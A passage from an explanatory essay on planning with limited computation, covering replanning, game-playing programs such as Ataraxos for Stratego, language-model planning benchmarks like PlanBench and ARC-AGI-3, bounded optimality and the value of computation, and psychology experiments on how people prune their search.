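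Engineers use the same idea, which they call model predictive control, to control chemical plants and vehicles. The controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again, so errors in its predictions have less time to build up. Binmore gives a similar reason for thinking again in a large world. A person with limited computing power will explore likely events more thoroughly than unlikely ones, so when an unlikely event happens, she would be foolish to stick to conclusions she reached before thinking it through.

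Replanning can work well even with a crude model. Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan built a planner called FF-Replan for problems in which actions have random effects. It treats each action as having only one possible outcome, follows the resulting plan until something unexpected happens, and then makes a new one. It performed best in the first international competition for probabilistic planning, in 2004, ahead of programs that took the probabilities into account.

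Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux later showed where this approach fails. In one of their problems, a car must cross a network of roads and may get a flat tyre on any stretch. The shortest route passes few places with a spare, while a longer one has spares all the way. A planner that ignores the chance of a flat takes the short route, and if the car then gets a flat and has no spare, no new plan can help. To replan well, a planner therefore needs some look-ahead to avoid situations it can't recover from.

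### Good-enough plans and repairable mistakes

Acting in the world may be easier than playing Go, because many plans for a day are good enough and people can usually correct their mistakes. It may therefore be misleading to compare planning a day with finding a perfect strategy.

The objection is right that the number of possible plans can be irrelevant. If one plan in 1,000 is good enough, and the planner can recognise such a plan, finding one by trying plans at random takes 1,000 attempts on average, whether there are a million plans or 10^96. Settling for a plan that is good enough is called satisficing.

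However, good plans can be much rarer than one in 1,000. If half the options at each of 96 steps keep a plan workable, only one sequence in 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) works. But a planner that notices each bad step immediately, undoes it and tries another needs only about two attempts per step, or about 192 in total.

That calculation fails if the planner notices a mistake too late or cannot undo it. If every choice carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreparable mistake, a planner has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 choices without one. It also matters whether an opponent is looking for mistakes to exploit, as in Go. Someone planning around the weather has no opponent, but businesses have competitors and computer networks have attackers.

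Whether acting in the world is easier than playing Go therefore depends on the task. Where it is easier, the planner doesn't have to evaluate every option, so the objection supports selective planning and gives no reason to think exhaustive planning is possible.

### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Researchers have used Stratego to test what happens when a game hides part of the board but keeps the other advantages of Go. Two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights another piece. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

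In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated player in Stratego's history. *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, dates the match to July 2025 and the paper's publication in *Nature* to 1 October 2026.

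Ataraxos uses a second network, trained on its own games, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of those pieces that fit the game so far. It tries its candidate moves in these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 turns with its main network choosing moves for both sides, and averages that network's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to them. The randomness is important because predictable play would reveal its pieces.

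In the match, Ataraxos used about 1,000 simulated continuations per move, a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a gap that would normally mean winning about two thirds of the points against the version without search. But search has to keep the move probabilities close to the network's original ones. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that enforced this, the rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the network alone, because the search had found moves that worked against the network's own play but failed against other opponents. Optimising against an inaccurate model carries this risk, and here the model was of the other player.

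*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar success in another game that continues while players think. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

A trained program can therefore play well despite hidden information and time pressure. But both programs learned from enormous numbers of simulated games. Ataraxos played 163 million, and the simulator for Generals.io produces over 40 million frames per second. Sokota and colleagues claim only that their methods put practical AI within reach for many problems with a fast, accurate simulator, and nobody has such a simulator for a career or a war.

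### Planning tests for language models

Language models can plan from a description in words, without a simulator built for the task. PlanBench, a set of tests introduced in 2022, measures how well they do this. Many of its problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks. Some versions replace words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. This makes no difference to a program that follows the rules, but it makes it harder to rely on familiar phrases.

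*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 50 disguised problems, three times each.

| Program | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Best result by a model without built-in reasoning, 2024 | 62.6% | 4.3% |
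| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 2024 | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with an external planning program | – | 100% |
| Gemini-3-flash | – | 97.0% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planning program | 100% | 100% |

o1-preview did worse on larger problems, solving only 23.6% of those with 6 to 20 blocks even with ordinary wording. It recognised only 27% of impossible problems and produced complete but unworkable plans for more than half of them. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

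In the later tests, Gemini-3-flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in each of four PlanBench sets without help. GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49%, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4's low scores may therefore be due more to how the test ran it (perhaps with little reasoning before each answer) than to its ability. When GPT-5.4 translated the problems into a formal language and left the search to a planning program, it solved 90% to 100%.

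In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with a separate program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when they replaced every name with a random string.

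These tasks accept any plan that works. In the blocks problems, Gemini often used the easy method of first putting every block on the table, which can take more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plans, and that they run on one processor core while a language model needs a large cluster. The tests are also small worlds that give the model every rule, the starting state and the goal, so they do not show whether it can work out what the problem is.

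### Rules that the planner has to discover

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this. It consists of simple turn-based games, played without instructions on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has to find out what the buttons do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at the first attempt.

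The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number of actions, squared, with a cap for players who do slightly better than the baseline. If a strong human player needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)^2, or 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a player who works out what to try next scores better than one who presses buttons at random.

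When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. One experiment suggests that planning was not always the obstacle. On one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness, software that researchers wrote to guide it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness can partly set up a small world for the model by telling it what to keep track of and which strategies to use, and the model could play the first game once someone had done this well.

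The scores rose quickly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. A model that completed every level with equal efficiency would score 70.3% if it used about 19% more actions than the human baseline. Current models can therefore discover the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people. But the games are much tidier than most of life, because nothing happens until the player acts and every game has a winning state that a person can reach within about 20 minutes.

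### Tasks that take a day or more

AI agents are models that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and teams of agents can work for longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

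No agent could plan 11 days of work step by step in advance, so these results are good evidence that subgoals and replanning can work over a very long horizon. But the tasks suit those methods unusually well. A long proof divides into smaller results that interact very little, because an agent can use a result without knowing how another agent proved it. A proof checker catches invalid steps, and agents can discard a failed attempt with little loss. Programmers have similar advantages when they can test their code and go back to an earlier version.

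*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and it provides exact feedback about what is correct. Running a company or a hospital provides much less of this feedback, and some of it arrives years later. Success at proofs and software is therefore weaker evidence that models can do such work, even when the tasks are equally long.

### The AlphaGo thesis

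Soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, *Where does AlphaGo go* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposed an "AlphaGo thesis", that a decision problem is tractable for people with limited resources if and only if it is tractable for a program with architecture, methods and resources similar to AlphaGo's. The thesis is a conjecture modelled on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple abstract computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. A press summary, *Where does AlphaGo go?* (2016), includes only half of the claim, that such programs can solve any decision problem that people can.

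Many later developments fit the conjecture. Programs that combine trained networks with search have mastered chess, shogi and Stratego, and reasoning models use related methods on problems stated in words.

The half that the press summary leaves out is easier to reject. If "tractable" means that someone can do the task well, programs can now do things no person can, such as beat Niemeijer in 15 games out of 20. If it has its complexity-theory meaning, AlphaGo's success is not evidence for either half, because AlphaGo chose good moves without solving Go. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not clearly separate these two meanings when they suggest that an AlphaGo-like approach could handle NP-hard problems in general.

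The other half fails if "AlphaGo-like" is meant strictly. AlphaGo had the rules of Go, a clear score and tens of millions of practice games. People can start on an unfamiliar problem without any of these. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 people two minutes each on games adapted from popular apps. Seven leading language models got the same amount of game time, with the games paused while they thought. Across 100 games, the best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score, and the models did worst at games that required memory, planning or learning how the game works. Newer models have overtaken all seven, and the later ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that much of the gap has closed. But a program built strictly like AlphaGo could not start such a test, because it would have no rules to search with and no earlier games to learn from. Even in Go, amateurs can easily learn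 to defend against the ring attack that beat KataGo.

If reasoning models counted as AlphaGo-like, some of these examples would no longer contradict the thesis, but the thesis would be much vaguer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer an extended version that is vaguer still, replacing the AlphaGo-like program with any network-like system that has enough adjustable parameters. This version is almost trivially true for any problem with a finite number of situations, because a large enough network could store a good action for each one, like one of Schoppers's universal plans, but somebody would still have to find those actions.

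## Deciding how long to think

A planner that cannot examine everything has to decide when to stop. Searching longer may turn up a better move, but possibly only after time has run out.

### Satisficing

A satisficer sets a standard in advance and takes the first option that meets it. Herbert Simon, the economist who proposed the idea, called this standard an aspiration level. Someone who decides to accept the first offer above £300,000 for their house is satisficing. They don't need to estimate what later offers might be or what waiting would cost.

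Satisficing therefore takes little computation, but the result depends on the aspiration level. Suppose option values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the planner loses 0.02 for each option it examines. If it already has an option worth a, the next one is better with probability 1 − a, and then by (1 − a)/2 on average. Examining another option therefore gains it (1 − a)^2/2 on average, which equals the 0.02 loss when a is 0.8. A planner with that aspiration level examines five options and ends up with 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, on average. With a level of 0.5 it would average 0.71, and with a level of 0.95, about 0.58.

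Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that this work never produced a general method for designing a planner with limited resources.

### The value of computation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard he called type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The value of computation is how much further thinking is expected to improve a decision, before deducting anything for the time it takes. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank credits Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with first turning this idea into a principled stopping rule for search. A program should stop when further search is worth less than the time it would take.

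Suppose move A is worth 0.60. Move B looks worth 0.55, but more thought would show that it is worth either 0.70 or 0.40, with equal probability.

| What thinking shows about B | Chance | Best move | Value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 0.70 | 50% | B | 0.70 |
| B is worth 0.40 | 50% | A | 0.60 |

A planner that thinks first gets 0.65 on average, compared with 0.60 for playing A immediately. The value of computation is therefore 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Thinking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is 0.02, but not if the penalty is 0.06. In both cases, a satisficer would play A if its aspiration level were 0.60 and investigate B if it were 0.65.

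Uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep thinking. If B could only turn out to be worth 0.58 or 0.52, the planner would play A either way, so the value of computation would be zero.

Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, estimated the value of examining a position as if it would have to move immediately afterwards. Frank points out that this can make it stop too soon. Suppose A is worth 0.60, B looks worth 0.48, and each of two steps of thought will raise or lower the estimate for B by 0.10, with equal chance. One step can raise B to at most 0.58, so it cannot change the decision and seems worthless. But if both steps raise the estimate, which happens a quarter of the time, B is worth 0.68 and beats A by 0.08. The two steps together are therefore worth 0.02 on average. If each step carries a penalty of 0.004 and the planner stops when the first step lowers the estimate, the average penalty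 is only 0.006.

MGSS* played much better than alpha-beta search when both examined the same number of positions. Frank warns that this does not mean it played better in the same amount of time, because choosing which positions to examine also takes time.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian propose judging programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average across the situations it will face. Such a program l maximises V(l, M, E), where M is the machine, E is the set of situations with their probabilities, and V is the average result. The result depends on when the program acts, so V already accounts for the time spent thinking.

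In one example, a program has three procedures for choosing an action. The fast one takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The program can run several in turn and acts on the best answer it has when time runs out.

| Time available | Best program | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 seconds | medium only | 0.50 |
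| Exactly 8 seconds | slow only | 0.70 |
| No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | slow only | 0.35 |
| A deadline at any moment in the next 10 seconds, all equally likely | medium only, or fast then medium | 0.25 |

In the last case, the slow procedure would have only a 30% chance of finishing in time, for an average of 0.21. The medium one would have a 50% chance, for an average of 0.25.

A designer can still write a good program without knowing how much time it will have. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. In this example, it runs nothing, then the fast procedure twice, then the slow one. On a computer four times as fast, it has the fast answer after half a second and the slow answer after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as that of any program on the original computer.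 If answers lose value with delay but there is no deadline, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, so Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level. A satisficing rule can therefore be part of a program that meets a stricter standard.

### The regress objection

Deciding whether to think about B also takes time. To be sure this calculation is worthwhile, a planner would need another calculation, which would also take time, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

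The objection shows that a planner cannot justify every step of its thinking by an earlier calculation. But it can still stop at a sensible point, because it can follow a rule without first calculating whether to follow it.

Some rules take almost no computation to apply, such as looking six moves ahead or stopping when the best move has not changed for ten seconds. Russell and Subramanian say that such rules have proved useful in practice, but that there is no reason to suppose they are optimal.

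A designer can also work out a rule in advance, so that the effort of deriving it is spread over many decisions. Russell and Wefald did parts of their calculation beforehand so that a program could quickly estimate the value of each computation during play. UCT similarly uses a fixed formula to divide its search effort.

Suppose thinking gains 0.05 in half of all decisions, as in the example of A and B, and nothing in the other half. Thinking always has a penalty of 0.02. A program that always thinks gains 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005 per decision on average. A program that first checks which kind of decision it faces, and thinks only when that helps, gains an average of 0.015 minus the penalty for checking. Checking is therefore better if its penalty is less than 0.01. The designer can do this calculation once and build the answer into the program.

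Bounded optimality avoids the regress within the program, because nobody has to justify each of its computations. But somebody still has to find the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Russell and Subramanian proved their programs optimal only in simple cases, and expected the strict standard to be hard to meet in larger ones. They therefore also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it can match the best program when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

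Because of the regress objection, we can't demand perfect reasoning about how to reason, but a planner with a good rule for when to stop may still stop at good moments. Psychologists have run several experiments to test whether people do.

### Stopping at a loss

People often stop considering a plan when it leads to a large loss. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a known amount. The volunteers had to choose sequences of two to eight moves, so they had up to 256 sequences to compare. Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) but opened the way to a gain of 140.

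Ignoring everything beyond a large loss removes nearly half the calculation in one three-move problem. This shortcut did no harm when the loss was 140, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. But it led to much worse results when the loss was 70. Losing 70 and then gaining 140 leaves a player 70 ahead, but someone who stops at the loss never considers the gain.

The volunteers nevertheless used the shortcut about as much in all three groups. Huys and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to stop evaluating a sequence at different points, and found that 40 of the 46 were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. The volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this did not explain the pruning.

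Huys and colleagues inferred this from the volunteers' choices, since they could not observe the planning itself. Their best model, which included this pruning and an attraction to boxes that had paid well before, predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model in which people evaluated every sequence to the end.

Huys and colleagues describe the pruning as a reflex. Alpha-beta pruning skips a line only after proving that it cannot affect the choice, but a large loss is not proof of that. The volunteers could sometimes overcome the reflex. In a three-move problem, those facing a loss of 70 often accepted it to reach the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss.

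### Following one line of attack

Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, observed more of the search directly. They gave 915 online participants a position from a game like noughts and crosses played on a larger board. The participants had to find a move that would force a win for X within three to five moves, and could try out moves for both sides on a practice board.

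Alpha-beta search had to examine between 49 and 97,098 positions to solve these boards, a roughly 2,000-fold range. The participants tried only 21 to 40 moves on average, and they did not search more on the harder boards. Their success rate fell on those boards, but only by a factor of two or three.

Participants saved effort partly by considering mainly moves on the lines that X's previous move could help complete. Amir and colleagues call this a "shutter". Participants with a narrow shutter found the winning move 49% of the time, and those with a wide one 21%. But a narrow shutter also made participants more likely to overlook a winning move for O.

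Better players may simply recognise the right line sooner, so the difference in success does not prove that a narrow shutter helps. Amir and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which they changed only the shutter. In most settings, a narrow shutter reduced the computation needed without lowering the chance of finding the win. A wider one was sometimes better on easy boards when the program's evaluations were unreliable.

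The shutter also helped a program trained with AlphaZero's method when its search was limited. With 50 simulations per move, the program's win rate in games starting from the experimental positions rose from 27% to 55%. When games started from an empty board, the shutter helped only if the program did no search. Every experimental position contained a forced win for X, so the shutter seems to suit positions where one side already has a strong attack.

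### Practice and planning depth

Beginners seem to manage with very little look-ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge the likely outcomes of board games from a set of 121 before playing them. A model that simulated about six games, looking only one move ahead at each turn, accounted for 81% of the variation in the average judgements. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65% and needed about 500 times as many board evaluations.

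People plan further ahead as they gain experience. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), 30 people played four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board against computer opponents over five sessions. The researchers estimated how far ahead each person planned by fitting a search program to that person's moves. The estimate rose by about a quarter of a move per session.

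By the last session, the players had gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features of the board. Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is probably too high, since it exceeds what players report and what earlier studies found. The fitted program often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, whereas people are better at knowing when to stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues let the program stop early, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice.

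Planning further ahead does not always improve play. Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but did not play measurably better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more features of the board, and that this cancelled out the benefit.

### Do people prune well?

People often prune well, but they keep using some shortcuts even when these are harmful. The volunteers who faced a loss of 70 kept ending their search at losses even though it cost them money. In other experiments, people adapted their search to the problem.

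In one task, participants moved a cartoon spider through a web with 16 hidden rewards and penalties. They could click on a place to reveal its value, but each click made them wait three seconds. There were only eight possible routes through the web, but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks. Deciding what to look at was therefore a much larger problem than choosing a route, which is consistent with the regress objection.

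On average, the 95 participants scored only 0.92 points less than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They usually explored the most promising route first and tended to stop when it was well ahead of the next best. In a later experiment, participants looked at the ends of the routes first when the largest rewards and penalties were there. They tended to start near the spider even when this had no advantage, so their choice of clicks was not perfect.

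These participants had advantages that many planners lack. They practised the same kind of problem repeatedly and got immediate feedback, and every revealed value stayed on the screen. Huys's volunteers had to keep partial sums in their heads, which may be one reason they relied on a cruder shortcut.

People also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the model that planned exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required best matched their first attempts.

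Chess players face harder problems, usually under a time limit. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe an analysis of more than 12 million online games. The analysis used Stockfish to estimate, for each position, how much better a move chosen by deep search would be than one chosen with little or no search. This difference corresponds to the 0.05 in the example of moves A and B. Players spent more time on positions where the difference was larger, and this effect was greater among stronger players.

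The finding does not show how players know which positions deserve more thought, since they can't run a deep search first. They may learn to recognise such positions. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how much of chess skill comes from recognising patterns and how much from searching further ahead. Players asked to count backwards while choosing a move play worse, and the effect is larger for experts than for novices, which suggests search matters. But stronger players are also better at reconstructing a position from memory. Nobody yet has a step-by-step model of how people plan in chess.
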